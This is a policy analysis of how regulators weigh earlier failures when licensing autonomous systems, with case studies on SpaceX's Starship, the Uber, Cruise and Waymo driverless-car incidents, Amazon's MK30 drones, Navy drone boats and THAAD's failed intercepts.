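SpaceX's Starship is harder to score because it has two reusable stages that each return to Earth, and SpaceX has changed both repeatedly. When a Starship flight goes wrong, the FAA adds a failure to the record and can also require an investigation, ground the vehicle until the investigation ends, and change the conditions of the next flight.

Starship Flights 7 and 8 broke up in 2025 and scattered debris above airline traffic over the Caribbean. According to ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, 21 aircraft appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid an emergency no-fly zone after Flight 7. Before Flight 9, which also ended in a mishap, the FAA nearly doubled the airspace it closed in advance. The larger closure made a failure less dangerous but not less likely. Either change would lower the calculated number of expected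 casualties.

The booster of Flight 12 failed during its return on 22 May 2026. The FAA required SpaceX to lead an investigation before launching again (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026). The FAA closed its review on 13 July (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight*, 2026), and SpaceX planned to fly again as early as three days later.

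The FAA then allowed more ambitious flights. It licensed Flight 14 as the vehicle's first attempt to reach orbit, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight*. For Flight 15, in November, SpaceX wanted to bring the upper stage, or ship, back over Mexico and Texas and catch it with the launch tower. *К исторической миссии Starship всё готово* (2026) reports that the licence came 3 hours and 45 minutes before liftoff, the latest in the programme's history. Thomas reported in *SpaceX's Historic Starship Flight 15 Still Awaiting FAA Approval Hours Before Launch* that the FAA usually issues Starship licences a day ahead and had not explained the delay that morning. Without an explanation, the lateness is not evidence of a dispute over the failure probability.

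Soha's *Viral khoảnh khắc tỷ phú Elon Musk hóa 'Iron Man đời thực'* (2026) describes Flights 14 and 15 in enough detail to apply the draft circular's scoring at least roughly.

| Flight and phase | What happened | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| 14, booster's return | Two engines did not restart | Partial or full failure |
| 14, ship in orbit | An engine problem cut the flight from ten hours to three | Partial or full failure |
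| 15, booster's return | A burn ended early and the booster was lost | Failure |
| 15, ship's return | The tower caught the ship | Success |

If the booster's trouble on Flight 14 counts as a full failure, the gap before the next failure is one flight. SpaceX should then review its method unless it had predicted at least a two in three chance that the booster's return would fail. If only the failure on Flight 12 counts, the gap is three flights and the threshold for the predicted chance is 22%. The answer for a partial failure is unclear because the FAA has left it to a later revision to explain how this check should treat partial failures.

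SpaceX had caught three boosters before, but they were an earlier version than the one on Flight 15. Under the draft, a significant upgrade would be a reason to give those catches less weight.

The booster's failure also shows why a certifier of control software may need a separate record of the software's performance. When the burn ended early, the guidance system detected that a catch was no longer possible and steered the booster out over the Gulf of Mexico, where it destroyed itself. The vehicle failed, but its autonomous control system seems to have done what safety required at that point. That judgement could change if the engineers find that the same system caused the booster to run low on propellant.

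Before this flight, all fourteen earlier ships had ended in the ocean, by design or by accident, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico*, and only the ship on Flight 14 had come back from orbit. The FAA adds half to each count, so one success and no failures give a failure probability of 25%. The case for flying over land presumably also relied on earlier suborbital returns and on the route. Lars Blackmore, who leads the Starship programme, said that the path lay almost entirely over desert and avoided cities, but that for 21 minutes the operators could not influence it, as Lidovky.cz's *Muskův Starship se vrátil z oběžné dráhy* reports.

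### Objections from the public and from industry

Critics concerned with public safety object that outsiders cannot check any of this. ProPublica obtained SpaceX's reports on Flights 7, 8 and 9, but the FAA blacked out most of each one, partly because SpaceX objected to their release. The FAA withheld SpaceX's estimates of where debris fell. Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told ProPublica that nearly doubling the closed airspace made sense only if the FAA had judged the earlier margin inadequate. He said that without the debris estimates, nobody outside SpaceX and the FAA can tell whether the pattern is "improving or repeating".

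This is a strong objection, because so much of the estimate depends on judgement. The operator decides whether a fault was a partial or a full failure, which rockets are similar, and how much a fix reduces a failure's weight. SpaceX has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, but the FAA could probably publish the score for each phase and the predicted failure probability without revealing much about them.

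The FAA adopted its present rules to streamline licensing, but companies complained that the rules made it more laborious, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). Six modifications to one licence took 10,747 hours of the agency's time, or about 1,800 hours each. A developer who learns by flying and changing prototypes is likely to need more modifications than one who flies a settled design, so this burden may fall most heavily on the companies with the most failures to fix.

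In October 2026 the FAA proposed to shorten the paperwork for safety analyses. Applicants must now address six items, including their assumptions and the justification for them, each time they describe a method of analysis. The FAA would let them submit three of the items once for the whole analysis and would condense the others. *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) describes three more changes the FAA proposed in November, on flight aborts, casualty calculations and uncontrolled reentries. None of the eight proposals would remove the duty to count earlier flights, but *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026) reports that a "major regulatory overhaul" is due in 2027.

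Removing repetition should do little harm, as long as applicants must still justify their choice of similar vehicles and weights. Those choices will matter more as launches become more frequent, because the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties applies separately to each launch and each reentry. SpaceX may now launch Starship 25 times a year from its Texas site and has asked for up to 456, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA reviews plan for up to 456 Starbase launches a year*. If every launch only just met the limit, expected casualties from launches there would rise from one every 400 years to one about every 22 years. The government expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year nationwide by 2035, which would mean one expected casualty a year if each only just met the limit.

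## What do the rules for driverless vehicles ask about earlier failures?

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California must report a year of its failures, but it need not collect new evidence for an ordinary software update. Federal, British and United Nations rules are mostly vaguer on both points. In two cases under the older rules, Uber's programme in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, the authorities knew less than the company did.

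### Uber's test cars in Arizona

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but does not regulate vehicles, reported on the crash in 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

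Some of the causes were Uber's own decisions. Its engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Because the software raised many false alarms, they had programmed it to wait a second before responding to an emergency. The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted automatic braking, but Uber's system disabled it while the computer was driving. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and the only safety driver was looking at her phone that night.

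In the eighteen months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 collisions in automated mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them. The Uber car hit something in only two, once a bent post beside a bicycle lane and once a parked car, after the safety driver had taken over. A regulator who saw only this list would have found little to worry about. The one-second delay would have been far more informative, because it showed that Uber knew its software could not reliably tell a real emergency from a false one.

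The Information reported in 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's test programme, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

Uber did not have to tell any regulator about these weaknesses. Arizona did not require companies to report crashes in testing, and the federal government only invited them to publish safety assessments. California required companies to get a test permit and to report collisions and disengagements. Uber refused to apply for a permit, so in December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 of its cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. The NTSB named Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash.

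Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through a new version of the software, which would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The replay is good evidence that the new version could handle that scene, but not that it could handle other pedestrians in other places.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits and a longer public record. In September 2022 it recalled the software of 80 cars after one turned left in front of an oncoming car and people were hurt. In April 2023 it recalled the software of 300 because one had mispredicted the movement of an articulated bus and hit its rear. That August a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet.

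On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended before the dragging, and they did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the staff had tried to play the whole video but a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had described the dragging aloud.

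The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its reasons included the safety of the cars and the misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise later admitted giving the federal government a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

In the recall that followed, Cruise estimated that such a crash would happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so a regulator could not have expected a test programme to find it. But regulators depend on companies to describe their own failures. Once Cruise had left out the most serious part of one failure, the DMV had reason to doubt its account of all the others.

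### Four sets of rules

California replaced its rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. Each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case. The DMV has wide discretion in judging it because the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" the company must rule out, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out.

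Manufacturers certify that their own driverless cars meet the standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as the agency explained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The federal government does not approve the cars before they go on the road. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls to find what the manufacturers missed. A bill before Congress in May 2026 would have stopped states from restricting a system whose maker had developed a safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

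On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, identifies this version as UN Regulation No. 185. The other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States can adopt through their own law. Manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system (procedures for finding and controlling risks). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that auditors must check the management system and that manufacturers must keep reporting on performance after the vehicles enter service.

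Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and the government aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a minister authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally. A named company must then make sure it continues to do so. That company must be competent, financially sound and "of good repute".

The table gives short answers to four questions about each set of rules.

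| Question | California | US federal | UN | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company disclose earlier failures? | Yes, from the past 12 months | Crashes and safety defects, as they arise | Through the safety case, with no set list among the main requirements | The Act leaves the details to later regulations |
| Does an ordinary software update restart the evidence? | No | No, because there is no approval to renew | Thresholds for updates are still under discussion | The Act does not say |
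| Do failures elsewhere count? | Clearly so only for heavy vehicles | Yes, nationwide, and some recalls abroad | Recognition between countries is under review | The Act does not say |
| Does a repeated fault have a fixed consequence? | No, the DMV decides | No, NHTSA decides | No, the approval authority decides | No, the minister decides |

### What a company must disclose

California's requirements are the most specific. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to test without a safety driver to count the past year's system failures and describe everything that contributed to each one. The company's safety case must also give examples of safety incidents and how it dealt with them. At the later stage, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to carry the public in driverless cars to report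 its test miles, as well as a year of collisions, hard braking and occasions when a car stopped in traffic and a person had to move it.

A twelve-month limit is reasonable for software that changes every few weeks, but it can leave out part of a pattern. An application in July 2023 would not have had to include Cruise's left-turn crash of June 2022, although Cruise also had the crashes with the bus and the fire engine. The DMV may ask for more information, but it has to know that there is an earlier failure to ask about.

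The older deployment rules also required the company to explain what caused each collision above a certain severity and what it had done about it. That requirement seems to have been dropped, and the new application relies on copies of the crash reports the company sent to NHTSA. This is a step backwards, because how much an old failure should count depends largely on the diagnosis and the fix.

Federal crash reporting is prompt. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). But the order requiring these reports covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report under it when a driverless car breaks a traffic law without hitting anything, even though the violation may reveal the same fault as a crash.

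California has partly closed this gap. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's behaviour was dangerous. The DMV can then ask for the software version, the causes and a list of all similar incidents. Sorting that list by version would show whether a fault remained after an update.

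The UN rules may come to include a stronger requirement for failures in testing. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises guidance that the engineering body SAE proposed in May 2026. If a vehicle collides during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause. If the driving system played a part, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how the final version deals with that cause. This is close to what a certifier needs, but guidance cannot add obligations to the regulation, and this guidance covers only collisions. It would not have applied to Uber's one-second delay until the delay contributed to a collision.

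The British Act makes it a crime for the responsible company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information they require, and the offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. A company in Cruise's position would therefore risk prosecution as well as the loss of its permit. The Act does not list the failures that a company must disclose, so its effect will depend on the regulations that specify what the company must provide.

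### What a software update changes

California requires a company to amend its permit before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher;
- a new area;
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

Each amendment requires an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, another 25,000 test miles.

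The list does not include updates to the driving software. A company must therefore collect new evidence to start its service an hour earlier, but not to retrain the network that recognises pedestrians. The rules also require companies to make updates available at least once a year when they are needed for safety. The minimum of 50,000 miles can be spread across software versions, so a company could drive 49,000 miles with old software and 1,000 with the version that will carry passengers.

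A good reason not to restart the count after every update is that companies would then delay fixes. But the required 50,000 miles is too short a distance to show much about rare failures. Even if a car drove that far without a serious failure, this would give 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. Sidley mentions a research summary that puts the distance needed to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Waymo's whole fleet was driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA (2025), so it covered 50,000 miles in a little over four hours. The minimum can keep an obviously unready car off the road, but the remaining evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

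The UN working group has not finished with this question. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics the group left for later. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, already requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects anything that an authority approved. For a learned controller, an update to the driving software seems almost certain to affect something approved.

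### Failures in other places

A heavy vehicle may drive up to 400,000 of its 500,000 test miles outside California, provided that the company also submits the reports that California would have required for those miles. This is a sound principle because a company that counts test miles from another state must also disclose its failures there.

The rules are less clear for light vehicles. The DMV asks applicants for copies of collision reports sent to NHTSA and does not limit them to California, but the request is part of an assessment of testing under California permits. A company could reasonably conclude that it need not include a report of a crash in Phoenix. Since the same software usually drives the cars in both places, the DMV would do better to ask explicitly for all the reports.

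Federal rules have no such gap within the United States, because crash-reporting and recall requirements apply nationwide. Vehicle manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about safety recalls abroad if they sell substantially similar vehicles in America. The British Act does not mention failures in other countries. A minister could consider them when judging a company's repute but does not have to.

The question is more pressing under the UN regulation, because countries that apply it generally accept one another's approvals. If a car approved in Germany keeps failing in Japan, the German authority needs to know. The working group has listed both mutual recognition and in-service reporting for further work.

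### Waymo and the school buses

In every American state, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on while children were still getting on or off. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and move the car off.

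The fault therefore came from an update, when a new part interacted with an old one that had caused no such trouble. Under California's list, a change like this would need no amended permit. But requiring another 25,000 miles of testing would probably not have helped. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault over about nine weeks, at two million miles a week. That is one citation per 1.5 million miles, so a 25,000-mile test would have had less than a 2% chance of producing one. A few dozen simulated encounters with a stopped school bus, repeated for each release, would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

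Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October. Tanya Topka, who runs its defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether there was a fix and whether the company would file a recall for it. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The incidents continued. By 1 December the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20, the latest of them after the fix, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding or leaving buses, and the company refused. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into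 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after the fix.

Another incident after the fix does not prove that the fix failed, because the cause may be different. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The cause was therefore at least partly new. Some incidents before the fix may also have had other causes, since Atlanta's schools reported cases going back to May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

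The timing of the incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. About nine of the weeks between mid-September and the end of March came before the fix was complete, and nineteen came after. If the rate of incidents was otherwise steady, a fix that halved it would still leave slightly more than half the incidents after the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

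The distinction between an old fault and a new one matters a good deal to NHTSA, even if it matters little to the families on those buses. If the recalled fault survived, Waymo's diagnosis or its testing was poor. If the car now fails because remote assistants give wrong answers, Waymo needs to train them better or make the car wait regardless of their answer. A recall defined by one software fault can end successfully while cars continue to pass school buses for another reason.

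### What follows from a repeated fault

None of the four sets of rules says how many times a failure can recur before a company must stop. California's rules come closest to a graduated response, because they let the DMV limit a fleet's size, hours, roads or weather conditions, or require a person in each car. The DMV may also suspend the permit for vehicles with an open federal recall. That power would have done little about the school-bus fault, because Waymo had already updated the cars when it filed the recall.

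On 11 November 2026 the DMV partially restricted Waymo's driverless cars, barring them from all California freeways but not from city streets. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo cars had driven into freeway construction zones on at least three days in April and May, and seven did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

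The DMV could act at once only if it found an "imminent hazard", which its rules define by the likelihood of severe injury, not the number of incidents. But repetition clearly affected the decision. The department referred to "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Although nobody was hurt in the construction zones, the decision seems right, because the company's best argument for returning to the freeway had been its first fix, which did not prevent further incidents.

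The DMV told Kelety (2026) that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken "effective corrective actions" (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The rules require data on how the company has dealt with the problem, but they set no minimum number of construction zones that the new version must handle, in simulation or with a safety driver, before it may return. Because one fix has already failed, the DMV would be justified in asking for more evidence than it accepted in July.

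It should also check whether the two recalls have something in common. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the construction-zone fault partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The school-bus software gave too much priority to keeping out of the way. In both cases, the software put a sensible goal ahead of a more important rule. Two examples do not prove a general weakness, but a review that treated the recalls as unrelated would probably miss one if it existed.

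A federal recall query can lead to a further recall, which NHTSA can order if the manufacturer resists. The agency also tracks unfinished fixes. When Waymo recalled cars that drove onto flooded roads, its interim fix was to restrict them in bad weather and update their maps. NHTSA (2026) told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy. The interim update had reached every affected car by 20 April, but CBS News reports that Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were still entering flooded streets.

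The UN rules leave the response largely to the authority that approved the vehicle. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers also have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The proposal addresses a difference between software and human drivers, because a fault in one software release can reach thousands of cars within days.

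Under the British Act, the minister can order a company to correct a problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Repeated faults could also cost a company its good repute, but the Act does not define the term. British law already applies a test of good repute to lorry operators, in which the authorities consider convictions and other evidence of fitness. If ministers follow that example, they should give more weight to a company's conduct than to its number of failures. Cruise's silence about the dragging would be strong evidence against its repute, while a fault that a company finds, reports and fixes on the first attempt should count very little.

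## How have drone and missile programmes decided after a run of failures?

Drone and missile programmes have often continued after a run of failures, and may drop even a stated requirement for doing so. In 1998, after the THAAD anti-missile interceptor had failed in all five intercept attempts, the US Department of Defense required three successful intercepts before the programme could enter its next phase. It dropped the requirement in 1999 after two successes. Amazon stopped deliveries with its MK30 drone for about two months after two of the drones fell from the sky in a test, and the Pentagon paused one supplier's contract after accidents with drone boats. In all of these cases, much depended on whether the failures shared a cause.

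### The FAA's flight tests for drones

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. For low-risk drones, the agency can grant one based mainly on flight tests, which it calls durability and reliability testing. The applicant flies the drone for many hours in the conditions where customers will use it. The FAA (2022) published final criteria for certifying the Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone, and several other models this way.

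The applicant must complete the tests without any failure that stops the drone from finishing its flight as planned, sends it out of control or out of its permitted area, or forces an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. A failure can therefore count even if it endangered nobody. Once a drone has begun the tests, the applicant must report all its flights, which makes it harder to omit failures. This duty does not cover prototypes that crashed before the tests began. The applicant must also deliberately cause likely failures, such as the loss of an engine or the radio link, and show that the drone stays under control.

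The criteria do not state a number of hours. The FAA had proposed to base the tests on the population density under the drone, but the final version bases them on the limits of the operating environment that the applicant describes. The FAA leaves the details of assessing failures to a separate document, the means of compliance. A related flight-test standard from ASTM (2020) covers electric drones that fly up to 400 feet above the ground with up to 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, which is about the energy of a 100-kilogram object moving at 94 kilometres per hour.

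A test can run for only so many hours, so passing it can't rule out rare failures. For example, 3,000 hours without a failure would give 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in 1,000 hours. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to the aviation magazine Flying. If each flight took 15 minutes and the drones failed once in every 1,000 hours, there would be 125,000 failures a year.

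The criteria also set no number of hours that an applicant must repeat after a failure and a repair. The FAA must therefore choose, like the reactor regulator, between restarting the count and asking for a longer run.

A delivery company also needs permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. The FAA has granted this through case-by-case exemptions (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*), so the effect of a failed test depends on how the agency judges each application. A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace the exemptions with general requirements. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA accepts, and those standards would largely determine how test failures are treated. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule went to government review on 10 July and that the FAA has until 7 December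 2026 to issue it. A transport official said in July that the final rule would closely follow the proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

### Amazon's MK30

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software on its MK30 drone in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped a package at a dummy house, climbed to 217 feet and cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, had given faulty readings. The software treated the drones as having landed and shut down the propellers.

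The second crash is weak evidence of a second fault, because both drones failed in the same way during the same software test. But it makes a random defect in one drone's sensor a much less likely explanation. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable-cause finding that a recent software update produced a wrong altitude indication.

Accounts differ on whether rain contributed. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says there was no rain in the area that day, citing the NTSB's final report. If the fault occurred only in rain, Amazon could have grounded the drones in wet weather while it corrected the software. If the drones fell on a dry day, that restriction would not have prevented the crashes, and testing the new software only in rain would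 have missed the conditions in which the old software failed.

The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, as backup landing sensors. The ground pushed them in when the drone landed. Futurism's *Droning On* reports that a source told Bloomberg the MK27's software was designed to confirm a landing only when two of three sensors agreed. If those sensors were the lidar and the two switches, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* reports that three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that keeping the switches might have prevented the crashes.

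These people are anonymous, and switches can fail too. Amazon could test their claim by running the old landing logic on December's false readings. If they are right, the MK27's record, like the Therac-20's, was poor evidence about a successor that lacked the old safeguard.

Amazon voluntarily paused its commercial service in January 2025 and changed the software, though it said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025) links to a report that deliveries resumed after two months and that sensor concerns had caused the pause. To judge the decision to resume, an outsider would need to know how many flights the corrected software had made, and in what weather.

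The MK30 had other failures in testing. Two MK30s collided in September 2024 while Amazon was testing flight with an engine out. In February 2025, during the pause, testers put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 to see whether the MK30 could land safely elsewhere. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the result as a collision with terrain or an object, with substantial damage to the drone. Because the testers provoked this failure, it should count for less than a similar collision during an ordinary delivery.

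On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane within minutes of each other in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30* (2025) records no injuries, but Flying reports significant damage and battery fires. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that the two crashes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem". Two drones hitting the same obstacle points to a shared cause, such as a common route or a type of structure their sensors detect poorly.

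Amazon's drones had shut down in clear air in December, whereas in October they flew into a crane. A longer test of the altitude software might never have included a crane, so the October crashes do not show that Amazon resumed deliveries too early. A critic of that decision would have to show that Amazon could have discovered the second problem while fixing the first, for instance because the same review had approved both the landing logic and the obstacle detection.

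An MK30 later clipped a cable in Waco, Texas. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB decided not to investigate. That decision is understandable for a minor incident, but the incident could help explain the serious one involving a crane, because cables and cranes may be hard for a drone to detect for the same reason.

### The US Navy's drone boats

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. The captain declined medical treatment.

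According to DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025), people familiar with the accidents blamed software errors and poor communication between the boats' control systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. StratNews Global, which carried the Reuters report, describes L3Harris as one of the companies whose software controlled some of the boats.

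Pausing one supplier's contract makes sense if its software caused the accidents. But if the fault lay in the messages between two companies' programs, the boat could accelerate under tow even if each program met its own specification, and a new supplier's software might have the same problem. The Navy would then have to test each combination of boat and software, and repeat the tests whenever either changed. Because the diagnosis comes from unnamed people, outsiders cannot tell whether the two accidents had the same cause or whether the Pentagon paused the right contract.

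The wider programme continued. Newswav's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson called the tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach". It also reports that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, and that the company was making dozens of boats a month. Building boats at that pace is risky because a fault found late will already be in many of them.

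### THAAD's six failed intercepts

THAAD (originally Theater High Altitude Area Defense) destroys ballistic missiles by crashing into them, which engineers call hit-to-kill. Its interceptor carries a kill vehicle that steers itself into the target during the last phase of flight. Lockheed Martin's prototypes missed in their first six attempts and hit in the next two. The causes in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense* (1999).

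| Intercept attempt | Date | Result | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 1995 | Miss | Error in the avionics software |
| 2 | March 1996 | Miss | Problem with booster separation |
| 3 | July 1996 | Miss | Overloaded sensor and signal processor |
| 4 | March 1997 | Miss | Kill vehicle's steering system |
| 5 | May 1998 | Miss | Booster fault |
| 6 | March 1999 | Miss | Kill vehicle's steering system |
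| 7 | June 1999 | Hit | |
| 8 | August 1999 | Hit | |

After THAAD's fifth miss, Lieutenant General Lester Lyles, who ran the Pentagon's missile defence organisation, told reporters that each miss had a different failure mechanism and that engineers had fixed the first four. This did not reassure him. In the Department of Defense's *Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) Program* (1998), he explains that when the same part keeps failing, engineers can sometimes find the root cause and redesign the part more easily.

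GAO's *THAAD Restructure Addresses Problems But Limits Early Capability* (1999), an audit for Congress, cites the Pentagon's test director, who found that poor quality control in manufacturing was a major factor in four of the first five misses. The other was the miss caused by the software error. In some of the four, debris had got into components on the production line.

In February 1994, before any interceptor had flown, Army auditors found 11 areas in which the contractor did not meet the contract's quality requirements, and warned that flight tests might fail as a result. Between September 1992 and July 1995, the contractor cut its quality assurance staff by two thirds. Another audit in August 1996 found that the problems remained. A certifier who had read the first audit would have had reason to doubt every component, including those that had not yet failed.

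A simplified example shows why fixing one fault after another was not enough. Suppose an interceptor has 20 critical components, each with a 5% chance of a manufacturing defect that would make the interceptor miss. The chance that all 20 work is about 36%. If engineers perfect one component after each of five misses, the chance rises only to 46%. If they instead improve the factory so that each component has a 0.5% chance of a defect, it rises to 90%. The five misses would look unrelated to anyone who compared only the broken parts, even though poor manufacturing caused them all.

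This kind of shared cause needs a different remedy from the MK30's. Correcting the altitude software would remove the December fault from every drone, but the defects in THAAD's components varied from one interceptor to the next. The Pentagon was also still flying old hardware. After the fourth miss, engineers spent more than a year on extra tests. The booster's steering mechanism passed, but it probably short-circuited on the next flight. After another ten months of retesting, an unreliable component caused the sixth miss.

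The sixth miss came from the same steering system as the fourth. The same fault may have persisted, or the system may have had two. A certifier cannot tell which from a record that names only the subsystem, and would need the engineers' diagnosis of the particular part.

Most of these misses are weak evidence about the guidance software, because a kill vehicle that cannot steer will miss however good its software is. The hardware failures are not evidence in the software's favour either, because they left few chances to test whether it could guide the vehicle to a target.

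### The Welch panel

In February 1998, before the fifth miss, a panel under retired Air Force general Larry Welch criticised the programme for a "rush to failure". Cerniello (1998), in *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems*, reports that the Pentagon had planned 20 THAAD flights in two years, then cut them to 13 to avoid further delay. GAO adds that the early schedule spaced the last seven flights only 30 days apart. Engineers had too little time to diagnose and correct one failure before the next flight, so the next test could fail for a reason they might have found on the ground.

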